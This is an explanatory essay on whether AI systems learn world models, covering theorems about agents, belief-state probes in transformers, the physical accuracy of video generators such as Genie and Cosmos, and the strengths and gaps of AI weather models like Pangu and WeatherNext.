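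According to the lay summary of *World Models in Pieces*, uniform reliability on all possible goals is impossible in complex environments. The proof is slightly narrower, since it exempts perfect agents and requires unlimited depth. The result makes the premise of Richens and colleagues hard to satisfy for long tasks, but it doesn't contradict their theorem, because they fix the depth in advance.

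Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. They offer the agent bets on that transition and check whether its choices fit the true probability, allowing for a failure rate δ below one half. If they do, the error in the recovered probability is at most

1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

In one comparison at n = 100, this guaranteed an error below 0.7 percentage points, while the earlier bound allowed an error of up to 5.3. The researchers also built a maze with 625 cells and put a key and a door at transitions that had passed. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent often got stuck in loops.

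However, certification requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it from a simulator or from records. It can show where an agent's model is right, but researchers can't use it to learn from the agent how an unfamiliar environment works.

Lu and colleagues also prove that when an agent does badly, there is a false model under which the same behaviour looks good. Suppose the driver switches between k = 3 and k = 4. The driver might be a skilled gambler who wrongly thinks the wheels grip 40% of the time, or a poor gambler who knows the correct figure is 70%. We cannot tell from the choices alone whether the model or the planning is at fault.

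### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed a deterministic agent that fully observes its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, with some drawbacks.

An agent that tosses a coin for each of the bets above will succeed at least half as often as the best agent, whatever the probability is, so this level of success doesn't show that it knows the probability. The proof for random agents therefore needs δ below one half, and its guarantee is weaker. For the train, with ten tries and δ = 0, the permitted error rises from about 0.14 to 0.32.

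Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The goal "at most six successes in ten or more than six" covers 1,024 sequences of successes and failures. One can instead ask a deterministic agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. With P = 0.7, three successes in a row (probability 0.34) are more likely than one failure (0.30), but four successes (0.24) are less likely. A perfect driver's choices in these two cases show that P is between about 0.68 and 0.72, a narrower range than from the ten-try bets.

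The theorem also extends to hidden states. Suppose every station looks the same, so the driver never has any idea where the train is. Cifuentes proves that an agent with a low enough failure rate still reveals the transition probabilities. The proof works because the goals refer to the true stations and set no time limit. A driver who presses buttons at random will eventually complete the ten tries without recognising any of them. Only the first press requires knowledge, because it is still a bet on the wheels.

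Cifuentes points out that an agent can achieve such a goal without realising it. If the goals refer to what the agent observes, the result can fail. For example, a driver who sees only grey, and whose goals mention only colours, can perform perfectly without knowing anything about the track. A penalty for slowness might also break the proof, since wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead assume that the environment can be reset, so an experimenter can recreate the same history and question the agent repeatedly from the same point. An agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must then encode a model of what it will observe, rather than of the hidden states. The resets can be imperfect. Returning the agent to roughly the same belief state is enough,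 and doing so adds a small, bounded error but greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

### Belief states inside transformers

To maintain a belief state, like the one for the toy train, a system has to model how the hidden states change and track which one is probably current. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested whether transformers learn to do the tracking.

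One of their examples is a machine that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Its three states, Z, O and R, are named after the digit due next (zero, one or random). An observer who starts with no information gives each state a probability of one third.

- After the digits 0, 1, the machine must be in state R. If the 0 had been the random digit, the fixed 0 would have come next, not a 1. So the 0 and the 1 were both fixed, and the random digit is due.
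- After the digits 1, 0, it is equally likely to be in state Z or state O.

In both cases, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case, but in the second it is 1 with probability ¾. An observer who kept only the prediction for the next digit would lose this difference, which is why next-token accuracy can fail to reveal a faulty model of Manhattan.

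The general rule for updating a belief η after observing token x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Here T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting x, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state. For a process called Mess3, the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on tokens from Mess3 and used a linear probe to find the same fractal in its 64-dimensional activations. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fractal collapsed to a point in the middle of the triangle.

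The fractal is weaker evidence than it looks, because in Mess3 the beliefs and the next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent, so a linear probe cannot show which of them the network represents. A second process gives better evidence. It emits two random digits followed by a third that depends on both, and many of its 36 belief states imply the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for next-token predictions. The match appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all layers.

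Transformers do not seem to reach these beliefs by applying the update rule one token at a time. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) traces the Mess3 fractal to the attention mechanism, which adds up contributions from earlier tokens, weighting distant ones less. This weighted sum produces a different fractal in the middle of the network, and only the final representation matches the true beliefs.

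Shai and colleagues used tiny networks and processes with three to five hidden states, and they did not test whether the networks used the beliefs. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) went further on both points. Six ordinary language models were given sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, 30 of them designed for the study. The models picked up the patterns without further training, and linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Targeted edits to that part of the activations left predictions about as accurate as before, while inserting an unrelated belief made them much worse. The models' predictions were still typically only about as accurate as those of a rule based on about the last four letters, so the models did not make full use of what their activations contained.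 Results for the smallest model were weaker.

Ordinary text is a harder test because nobody knows its hidden states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) addressed this by having a language model write text while a known hidden variable influenced its choice of words. The variable had eight values arranged in a ring. A small transformer trained on this text represented the correct belief about the variable with an R² of 0.49. A control network, trained on text in which the variable jumped between values at random, reached 0.41. So most of the 0.49 comes from recognising the current value from recent words, and only the remaining 0.08 suggests that the network had learned how the variable moves.

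### What "contain" means

Belief-state experiments examine a network's internals, whereas the theorem needs only the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model. They have not shown that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models* (2025), but "contain" is closer to what they proved, though it can also overstate the result.

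Two train drivers could make identical choices in different ways. One remembers that the wheels grip 70% of the time and calculates every bet from that figure. The other looks up each goal in an enormous table that lists which button to press. The theorem applies equally to both. But if someone changes the first driver's figure to 40%, all of that driver's bets change, along with any travel plans that depend on the wheels, whereas changing one entry in the table changes only one answer. The first driver has an internal state that represents how well the wheels grip and can be wrong about it, while nothing in the table seems to play that role.

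Real agents are likely to have a real representation, like the first driver, because the number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that no memory could hold a full table of answers. A capable agent therefore has to compress its answers, and an estimate that serves many goals is an efficient way to do it. However, some of the answers could also come from a collection of local rules, like the one in Othello-GPT.

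Richens and colleagues infer that the model must be in the agent's activations, because the activations determine its choices. This doesn't seem to follow, since in any one decision the activations only have to determine which button to press. The figure of 0.7 comes from comparing many decisions, so it may exist only in the network's weights, which stay the same from one goal to the next. A probe of the activations at a given moment might not find it.

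To check whether an agent uses a representation, researchers can edit the representation and see whether the agent's choices change to match, as they did with Othello-GPT. Richens and colleagues object that this risks circular reasoning, because it assumes that the agent will respond sensibly to the edit. But the edit can have no effect, as happened with the pendulum's energy, so the test does not guarantee a positive result.

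### Thermostats, doorstops and detectives

An older theorem shows how much such results depend on the definition of a model. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator keeps something within limits, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as a model, roughly, if its behaviour mirrored the system's in simplified form.

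*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports that critics find Conant and Ashby's definitions of "model" and "goodness" loose, and say their proof does not clearly establish the theorem's main claim. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the proof covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Richens and colleagues make a more basic objection. They read Conant and Ashby as proving only that the best regulator responds to each state in a fixed way, which would be true even of a regulator that does the same thing in every state.

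Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement that does hold for every good regulator, but its models depend partly on an observer's interpretation. For example, an observer can treat a thermostat with the heating on as "believing" that the room's current temperature is one from which the thermostat, starting in that state, will keep the room between 19 °C and 25 °C. They prove that beliefs assigned this way always change consistently as new readings come in.

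A doorstop also has a model under the same theorem. It has only one state, so its "belief" that the door is somewhere acceptable never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast it with a detective's, which changes with every clue. They conclude that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having a model, but that this may not be worth doing.

The result of Richens and colleagues is stronger than this. A doorstop could not pass their test, because the right bet depends on k and on how the environment behaves. The recovered model also consists of numbers that an outsider can check against the world. But that model can misrepresent the world only a little, because the original theorem assumes that the agent succeeds and then recovers the true probabilities to within the bound. They also mention a variant that assumes only that the agent acts consistently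 with its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate, but the variant assumes that the agent has a model instead of proving it.

### Knowledge and real agents

Richens and colleagues write that a capable agent must have *learned* its model, but their proof does not involve learning. A policy assembled by chance would satisfy the premises if it happened to suit its environment, like the compass that rusted in the right direction. To credit an agent with knowledge, we also need to know that its training would have produced different choices if the environment had been different. This is a reasonable assumption for most trained agents, but it has to be justified by facts about their training.

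The recovered model includes the effects of actions, which a passive predictor doesn't have to learn, but it may not include what causes what within a single state. If pressure and a barometer's needle change together, an agent could achieve every goal in that environment without knowing which drives the other. Richens and colleagues contrast this with an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, which showed that agents must learn about causes to adapt to changes in the environment itself.

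Real systems depart from the theorem's premises. A household robot or a software agent works in an open environment, sees only part of it, and has to act while it changes. Nobody can list the states of such an environment, let alone offer bets on every transition between them. Real tasks also have deadlines, whereas "eventually" sets no time limit.

The assumption about competence matters most. All the information used in the proof comes from bets about frequencies, and an agent may be good at practical tasks without being good at these bets. A driver who always gets the train to the right station but bets at random fails the test, however much the driver knows about the track. So when a company reports that its agent completes most of its assigned tasks, the theorem does not imply that the agent has an accurate model of the places where it works. The agent could fail badly at one rare step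 and still have an excellent average.

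## Video generators: physics learned from watching

The evidence in the theorem about capable agents comes from their choices, but most video generators learn without making any. They train on recordings of real events and learn to produce similar footage. The recordings show plenty of physics, such as cups falling and balls bouncing off walls. Companies now use generated worlds to train robots and test cars, so it matters whether the generators have learned how objects move or only what motion looks like.

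### From noise to frames

A typical video generator is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. An encoder first compresses each training clip into a smaller array of numbers, X₀. Training then mixes this with random noise, ε. In the version that *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) uses, the mixture is

Xₜ = (1 − t)X₀ + tε,

where t runs from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture and has to predict ε − X₀. Suppose one number in the clip is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.5. The mixture is 0.2, and the right prediction is −1.2. Subtracting t times the prediction from the mixture gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, the original number. To make a new clip, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps, guided by a text prompt, a picture or some opening frames.

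Many of these networks work on all the frames of a clip together, so the end of the clip can influence the beginning. An interactive generator can't do this, because the later frames depend on buttons that nobody has pressed yet. It has to draw each frame from

p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ),

the distribution of the next frame given every frame and action so far.

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2 as a model that turns one picture into a 3D environment that a person or an AI agent can explore with a keyboard and mouse. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced in *Genie 3* that its successor generates 24 frames per second in real time. PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google's Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025) quotes Google's explanation that if the user returns to a place after a minute, the model has to refer back to what it generated a minute ago. So the street behind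 the player seems to persist only as far as the model can recover it from earlier frames.

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on October 27, 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*. The model adds sound and speaking characters, and users can change the weather or add people by typing while the simulation runs. Other Gemini models help keep the scene coherent. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists the model's limits. Interaction lasts a few minutes, and objects can change or drift, especially in longer simulations. Complex interactions between several independent agents remain a research problem.

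It is hard to find out what such a model represents. Researchers could compare Othello-GPT's activations with a known board, but nobody has a complete list of the facts that make up a street scene. Text prompts add another difficulty. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when an apple falls in a generated video, the model may have worked out that it would fall, or the prompt may have described the fall.

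### A ball that speeds up by itself

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) avoided both difficulties in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* by using no text and simulating a two-dimensional world in which they knew every object's position and speed. Their models are tiny by today's standards, but the study is still one of the clearest tests of what a generator learns from watching.

The researchers trained diffusion models from scratch on up to 3 million clips. In one set of clips, a ball moved sideways at a constant speed. In the others, two balls collided or a ball fell while moving sideways. Each model received three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest of a 32-frame clip. A program then measured the balls' speeds in the result.

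For the ball moving at constant speed, the average error was 0.012 when the speed and size were within the training range. That is nearly perfect, because the measuring program had an error of 0.010 even on correct videos. Outside the training range, the average error was 0.427. More data did not reliably help. As the training set grew from 30,000 clips to 3 million, a medium-sized model's error outside the range fell from 0.433 to 0.328 and then rose to 0.358.

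The model only has to learn that the ball keeps moving at the speed shown in the opening frames. But when Kang and colleagues trained a model on speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, it tended to make balls with speeds in between slow down or speed up until they resembled the training clips. With a narrower gap, it got most of the missing speeds right. In collisions, too, it did well on missing speeds that were surrounded by training examples, and badly on speeds outside the training range.

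Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the closest training example instead of learning a general rule. In one test, they trained a model on clips of balls moving right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0 and on mirror images of those clips. When they gave it a slower ball moving right, the ball sometimes reversed direction in the generated video. The model can't have been matching examples by velocity alone, because a ball moving right at 1.0 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. It may have been matching something about the picture, such as the ball's position.

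To find out which features count most, the researchers trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it a blue ball. The ball turned into a blue square. A red square turned into a ball, and this pattern held in all 1,400 tests. Testing other pairs of features gave the full order of priority: colour, size, velocity, then shape. The training clips fit both the rule "objects keep their shape" and the rule "blue things are square", and the model's inductive bias favoured the wrong one.

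This suggests that the models relied heavily on appearances, but the study's evidence comes only from their output. When a slow ball speeds up in a generated video, the model may have encoded its speed wrongly, or encoded it correctly and then continued the motion wrongly. A probe for speed could help show which happened.

The models did better at combining familiar things. In a second simulated world, each scene contained four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and balls, which makes 70 possible combinations. People judged whether the model's clips of ten unfamiliar combinations looked physically implausible. They judged 67% implausible when the model had trained on six combinations, 18% when it had trained on 30, and 10% when it had trained on 60. The number of training clips also grew, from 600,000 to 6 million, so the greater variety of scenes may not explain all of the improvement.

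### Filmed experiments

The Physics-IQ benchmark tests generators on real footage of 66 experiments, each filmed from three angles. Most of the experiments involve solid objects or fluids. A generator receives either the first three seconds of film or a single frame from just before the event, and has to produce the next five seconds. In an example from *GEOPHYS* (2026), the frame shows the first domino tipped but not yet touching the second.

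A spilled drink never spreads exactly the same way twice, so the researchers filmed two takes of every experiment and used the second as a standard. If the areas of movement in the generated clip overlap with those in the first take by 0.3, and the two real takes overlap by 0.6, the generator scores 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 on that measure. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) averages four such ratios, which cover where movement happens, when it happens, how much there is, and how far the pixels differ. A score of 100 means the generated clip is at least as close to the first take as the second take is.

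Rädsch and colleagues also audited the benchmark. Of the 198 test clips, 69 had unclear or incorrect prompts, and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. After the researchers corrected these faults, six generators scored between 25 and 35.

The audit shows how much a score can depend on things other than physics. With the original prompts, OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 40.6 in October 2025 but only 15.7 six months later. Better prompts raised the later score to 26.5, largely because the camera no longer moved when it should have stayed still.

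*World Models Need a Physical Registry*, from October 2026, reports higher scores:

| Generator | From one frame | From three seconds of film |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 39.8 | 37.7 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 37.3 | 46.5 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 42.7 | 48.0 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano with a registry | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| The same, choosing one of ten attempts | 45.8 | 52.1 |

The Cosmos models, made by Nvidia, gain between five and nine points from seeing the film. This makes sense because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. (MiniMax H3 does slightly worse with the film, for reasons that the scores don't reveal.)

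The "registry" is meant to give a generator a separate place to represent what will happen. According to the paper, an ordinary generator's internal tokens mix appearance with motion. The registry adds slots that start with another network's forecast of the scene and trains them to match what actually happens. It adds only 0.45% more parameters, but it raised the performance of the 16-billion-parameter Nano above that of the 64-billion-parameter Super.

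In a controlled comparison, the registry raised a generator's score from 41.3 to 51.2, while training its ordinary tokens to match the same kind of features raised it only to 41.8. The comparison somewhat overstates the registry's benefit, because the generators had trained on the same experiments filmed from another angle. When the training data excluded the benchmark's films, the gain was 1.5 to 6.3 points. These results suggest that the original generators lacked a forecast of motion that they could use well. The generators may still have represented some motion, since a network can contain information it doesn't use, as the pendulum network did.

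### Why a convincing video can be wrong

A comparison with film can be unfair to a clip that takes a different but physically possible course. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore measured whether generated motion obeys physical laws in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*. One of their 40 tasks is a ball thrown at 45 degrees. Without air resistance, it rises to a height of H = v²/4g and lands at a distance of R = v²/g, so

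H/R = 1/4.

The speed v and the strength of gravity g cancel out of the ratio, so a program can check it in pixels without knowing how large the scene is supposed to be.

The best of eight generators, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, scored 57.8 out of 100. MiniMax H3 scored 54.9 and Cosmos 3 Super 42.5. Animations programmed to obey the laws averaged 97.5 on the physical measurements, so measurement errors probably explain little of the generators' shortfall.

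A falling ball is the clearest example of how a video can look right but get the physics wrong. The total distance fallen after equal intervals should grow as 1, 4, 9, 16, but a ball falling at a steady speed (1, 2, 3, 4) also moves smoothly downwards and keeps its shape. Every free-fall video passed an automatic check for visual consistency, but the average score was only 26.6. At least 12 of those points came from the consistency check, so the physical measurements averaged no more than about 17 out of 100.

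The original Physics-IQ study had also found little correlation between visual realism and physical understanding. One likely reason is that training rewards a generator for the whole picture. A ball 20 pixels wide takes up less than 0.05% of a frame with 1,280 by 720 pixels, so putting it in the wrong place adds little to the total error compared with poor background textures. Human ratings may not correct this, because people often disagree about which video has the better physics. In Gao and colleagues' study, annotators agreed on how to rank a pair of videos only 57% of the time.

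The scores also vary from task to task. All eight generators scored above 93 when water had to settle at the same level in connected vessels. For light reflecting off a surface, Seedance scored 96 and Cosmos 3 Super scored zero. All eight failed completely on the physics of a melting block of ice with a stone inside. The water level should fall, because the floating ice displaces extra water equal to the stone's weight, while the sunken stone displaces only its own volume. Someone who has watched many ice cubes melt would expect the level to stay the same unless they also understood displacement.

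Some low scores come from videos that failed the consistency check, which get no credit for physics. On the hardest tasks, only 57% of videos passed the check. A zero can therefore mean that the ice never melted in the video, rather than that it melted wrongly.

### Testing for surprise

A model may have learned more than the videos it generates show. Researchers can test this by adapting a method from studies of infants, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. They prepare two matching videos of a ball rolling behind a screen. When the screen lifts, the ball is there in one video and missing in the other. The model predicts what comes next in each video, and the researchers measure how far its prediction is from what actually appears. The model passes if this error, called surprise, is larger for the impossible video, which would happen half the time by chance.

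Researchers have used this test on Meta's V-JEPA models, which predict a compressed summary of a video's missing parts instead of their pixels. According to *World Models Need a Physical Registry*, earlier work found that the representations in such models are sensitive to violations of intuitive physics. Other researchers have used V-JEPA 2 to choose the most plausible of several generated videos.

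If the videos are well matched, passing this test is good evidence that the model predicts that hidden objects continue to exist. No pixel shows the ball while it is hidden, so the prediction can't come from the ball's current appearance. But a vanishing ball is a gross violation of physics, and a model that detects it could still miss a subtler one, such as a ball that falls at a steady speed instead of accelerating.

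### What the camera leaves out

A video may not show a fact needed to predict an event until after the event has happened. Suppose a ball rolls at speed v towards a stationary ball that looks identical, and no energy is lost when they collide. If the two have equal masses, the first ball stops and the second moves off at v. If the second is three times as heavy, perhaps because it is solid metal under the paint, the first bounces back at v/2 and the second moves off at v/2. Because the videos are the same up to the moment of impact, a model can at best learn how often each outcome occurs.

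Kang and colleagues removed this problem by giving all their balls the same density, so that a ball's size determined its mass. Smaller ambiguities remained. When a ball was almost exactly as wide as a gap, the pixels did not show whether it would fit, and the model sometimes produced the wrong outcome.

Watching two balls collide reveals the ratio of their masses, but not the masses themselves. If both balls were ten times as heavy, every frame would look the same. That doesn't matter for making videos, but it does for a robot that has to pick up a ball. Video also may not show why something moves. A steel ball that swerves on a table may be following a slight slope or a magnet underneath, and the correct prediction of its path after someone moves the table depends on which it is.

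Recordings are also a poor guide to what would have happened if people had acted differently. In dashcam footage, hard braking often comes just before a crash, as a falling barometer comes before a storm. A model that learned only this pattern might generate crashes more often when its user brakes. Footage that shows the obstacle would help, since the model could compare drivers who braked for it with drivers who didn't. But the pattern would still mislead the model if drivers were braking for something the camera missed.

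An interactive generator will still produce a video for almost any request. *Genie 3*, NeurIPS's summary of a conference talk, says that typing new events into a running world lets users "model counterfactuals". The resulting video shows what might have happened, but the training data may not contain the evidence needed to determine what would have happened.

### More footage, actions and robots

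Supporters of video models can argue that more and better data will close these gaps. Kang and colleagues' models did well inside the training range but failed outside it, which partly supports this argument, because a large enough collection of videos might leave few everyday situations outside that range. Size also helps. Cosmos 3 Super scored about five points more than Nano from a single frame. But adding the registry raised Nano's score by slightly more than that, so the way a generator represents motion may matter as much as its size.

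Data about actions fill a different gap. Ordinary videos already show people pushing, dropping and steering things, and the first Genie model learned to infer players' actions from unlabeled game videos. Recorded commands are better because they show which changes the agent caused. They are most informative when the actions vary independently of the circumstances. For example, a test driver who brakes at random moments on an empty track provides the comparison missing from the dashcam footage, much as the random taxi rides revealed streets that no sensible route would use.

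Robots can also measure properties that a camera can't, such as weight. If a robot needs a force of 2 newtons to hold up one ball and 6 to hold up another that looks identical, the second is three times as heavy, and the robot can measure this before any collision. The survey *World Models* (2026) leaves open whether passively watched video is enough for a true model of an environment. For some facts it seems not to be, because adding more recordings can't distinguish two situations that produce identical ones, while a different sensor or a deliberate test can. The supporters are therefore right that action data and robot experience would help, but their case is weaker when they rely on scale alone.

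### Testing cars and robots in generated worlds

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, introduced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3 and generates camera images and lidar readings, which are distances measured by laser. Engineers can use it to test driving software in situations too rare or dangerous to arrange on a real road.

The quality of such a test depends on details that may be invisible. A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) needs a braking distance of

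d = v² / 2μg,

where μ measures the tyres' grip. On a dry road with μ = 0.7, this is 14 metres. If a wet road halves the grip, it is 28 metres. Suppose a generated road looks wet but the car brakes as if it were dry. Software that brakes 20 metres before a pedestrian passes the test, and would hit the pedestrian in reality. As TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* warns, an AI trained on inaccurate physics may become very good at solving problems that don't exist outside the simulation.

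More tests would not reveal this error. If software gets through 3,000 randomly chosen generated encounters without a crash, we can be about 95% confident that its crash rate in the generated world is below one in 1,000, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Running a million encounters would make that estimate more precise, but no closer to the crash rate on real roads.

Tests of robots in a video generator can also go wrong if the captions describe the outcome. In one experiment, Google DeepMind had a Gemini model write a detailed plan for a task and pass the steps to Genie 4 as captions while it generated the scene. As with the falling apple, if a caption says that the robot picks up a pipette, Genie 4 may show it doing so whether or not a real gripper could hold one. The video can help people visualise a plan, but it is weak evidence that the plan would work. A better test would give the simulator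 only the robot's motor commands and have it predict the outcome.

Engineers can check a generated world against reality much as Physics-IQ does. They give the model the opening seconds of a recorded drive, along with the driver's actual steering and braking, and compare its continuation with what happened. Good agreement on many wet roads would justify some trust in the model on the next wet road, but less in a flood. Engineers have the fewest recordings of the rare events for which they most need a simulator. Traffic also involves many drivers and pedestrians reacting to one another, and Google DeepMind lists such interactions among the unsolved problems for Genie 4.

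A failure in a generated world is therefore often more useful than a pass. If the driving software hits a generated cyclist, engineers can recreate the scene on a test track with a dummy and check whether the fault is real. If it avoids the cyclist, they still need a reason to think that a real cyclist and real brakes would have behaved the same way.

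## AI weather models: skilled forecasts and unseen extremes

Weather forecasts can be checked against the real weather within days, whereas a generated street has no real outcome to compare it with. Meteorologists also have decades of records and know the main equations that govern the atmosphere. Weather is therefore a good test of whether a network that predicts well has learned how the atmosphere works, and whether that knowledge extends to storms more violent than any in its training data.

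### Learning from reconstructed weather

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into cells, solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them over a short time step, and repeats. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran one such model, ICON, with cells about 20 km wide and steps of 36 seconds. Such models use approximate formulas for anything smaller than a cell, such as a single thundercloud.

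A learned model starts from past weather instead. Most train on ERA5, a *reanalysis* by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by running a physics-based model and continually correcting it with the observations from the time. Pangu-Weather, a learned model from 2023, trained on 39 years of ERA5. It describes the atmosphere with five quantities at each of 13 levels and four more at the surface. That makes 69 numbers for each point on a grid of 721 by 1,440, or about 72 million in all. Training adjusts the network N until it turns the state at one time into a good estimate of the state a fixed step later:

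x(t + Δt) = N(x(t)).

A network that predicts the weather 24 hours ahead makes a ten-day forecast in ten steps, using each output as the input to the next step. Its developers don't give it the laws of motion. It also needs much less processor time than a physics-based model. In Selz and Craig's experiments, a set of three-day forecasts took 16 hours of processor time with Pangu, a neural network, and 2,900 hours with ICON, a physics-based model.

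### Hurricane forecasts

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, *Nature*, August 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, one of the strongest learned models. The model trained on about 20 terabytes of global weather data and a 10-megabyte database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The small database matters because the global data, with grid cells about 28 km wide, understate a cyclone's strongest winds.

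For storms in 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day forecasts of position were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. Its three-day forecasts of wind speed were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised American hurricane model. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain of one day. It also reports that the model helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica in 2025.

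For the 2026 season, Google DeepMind increased the number of scenarios for each cyclone from 50 to 1,000. The National Hurricane Center received the model's experimental forecasts during the 2025 Atlantic season, and Alet and colleagues report that its forecasters have begun to use them to prepare official forecasts. Forecasters at other tropical cyclone centres have adopted them too.

### Disturbances that no archive contains

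The orbit network also predicted very well, and its grasp of gravity turned out to be doubtful. To find out whether Pangu had learned how the atmosphere works, Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, gave it situations unlike any in its training data. They started from the average weather of a whole season, which is smoother than the weather on any real day, and added a disturbance in one place. Pangu would normally change even the average state, so they subtracted that change at every step:

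x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f.

Here x̄ is the average state and f is any heating they supply. Without a disturbance, the formula returns x̄ for ever, so anything that happens is a response to the disturbance. Hakim and Masanam expected the whole globe to react at once, because nothing in training forbids it. In all four experiments, the effects instead spread outwards from the source, much as theory predicts:

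- *Tropical heating.* Slight, steady warming near the equator produced the wind pattern that textbooks describe, and a train of waves that moved into higher latitudes over 20 days.
- *A winter disturbance over the Pacific.* It grew into realistic storms with fronts. Smaller storms called polar lows, which are common there in winter, formed behind it.
- *Low pressure without wind.* Air should start to flow into the low, and the earth's rotation should then turn it until it circles the low. After one hour, Pangu's wind was blowing inwards at about 5 m/s, and after six hours it ran nearly parallel to the pressure contours. On the equator, where the rotation has little effect, the wind turned more slowly.
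- *A weak low over the tropical Atlantic.* Lows shallower than about 5 hPa (hectopascals, the usual unit of air pressure) failed to intensify, while deeper ones became hurricanes. When the researchers removed all water vapour from the air, a storm that had grown rapidly died away instead.

These tests resemble the edits to Othello-GPT, except that they change the model's input rather than its activations. The last test is the most informative because no day in the archive has a completely dry atmosphere, so Pangu could not have copied the outcome. But it might have learned only that storms in drier air tend to be weaker, not that condensing vapour supplies their heat. The agreement with theory is also mostly qualitative, because Hakim and Masanam did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model.

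### Errors that grow too slowly

Selz and Craig found that Pangu had not learned the butterfly effect. In the real atmosphere, the smallest errors grow fastest. They multiply around thunderstorms within hours and then spread to larger weather systems, so even nearly perfect measurements would not allow forecasts much beyond two weeks.

The researchers took 50 slightly different versions of the weather on 26 June 2021, which reflected the usual uncertainty in measurements, and ran each one forward for three days. They then shrank the differences to a thousandth of their size and repeated the experiment. They measured how far the forecasts diverged by

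DKE = var(u) + var(v),

where u and v are the eastward and northward winds and the variance is taken across the forecasts. With the tiny differences, this spread shot up in ICON during the first few hours. In Pangu it grew only 3.1 times in three days, and ended up about 100,000 times too small.

The error matters when estimating how predictable the weather is. Suppose the spread grew fivefold each day, whatever its size. Making the initial spread a million times smaller would then extend the forecast by log(10⁶)/log(5), or about 8.6 days, and another millionfold reduction would add 8.6 more. Pangu behaves roughly like this, which wrongly implies that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. The error does little harm to today's forecasts, because the two models' errors grow at similar rates when they start from realistic uncertainties.

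In a follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig tested six AI models of different designs. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed rapid early growth, but it came from numerical noise and in some cases depended on the type of processor.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. It demonstrates this with a simplified system of 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks that received only the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well but did not reproduce the butterfly effect. Networks that received all the variables at short intervals showed something like the effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Pangu shows a similar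 trade-off. Its 24-hour version gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but its one-hour version, which takes 24 times as many steps, does so for only 2.0 days. As with the short-memory orbit network, the version that behaves more like the physics predicts less well.

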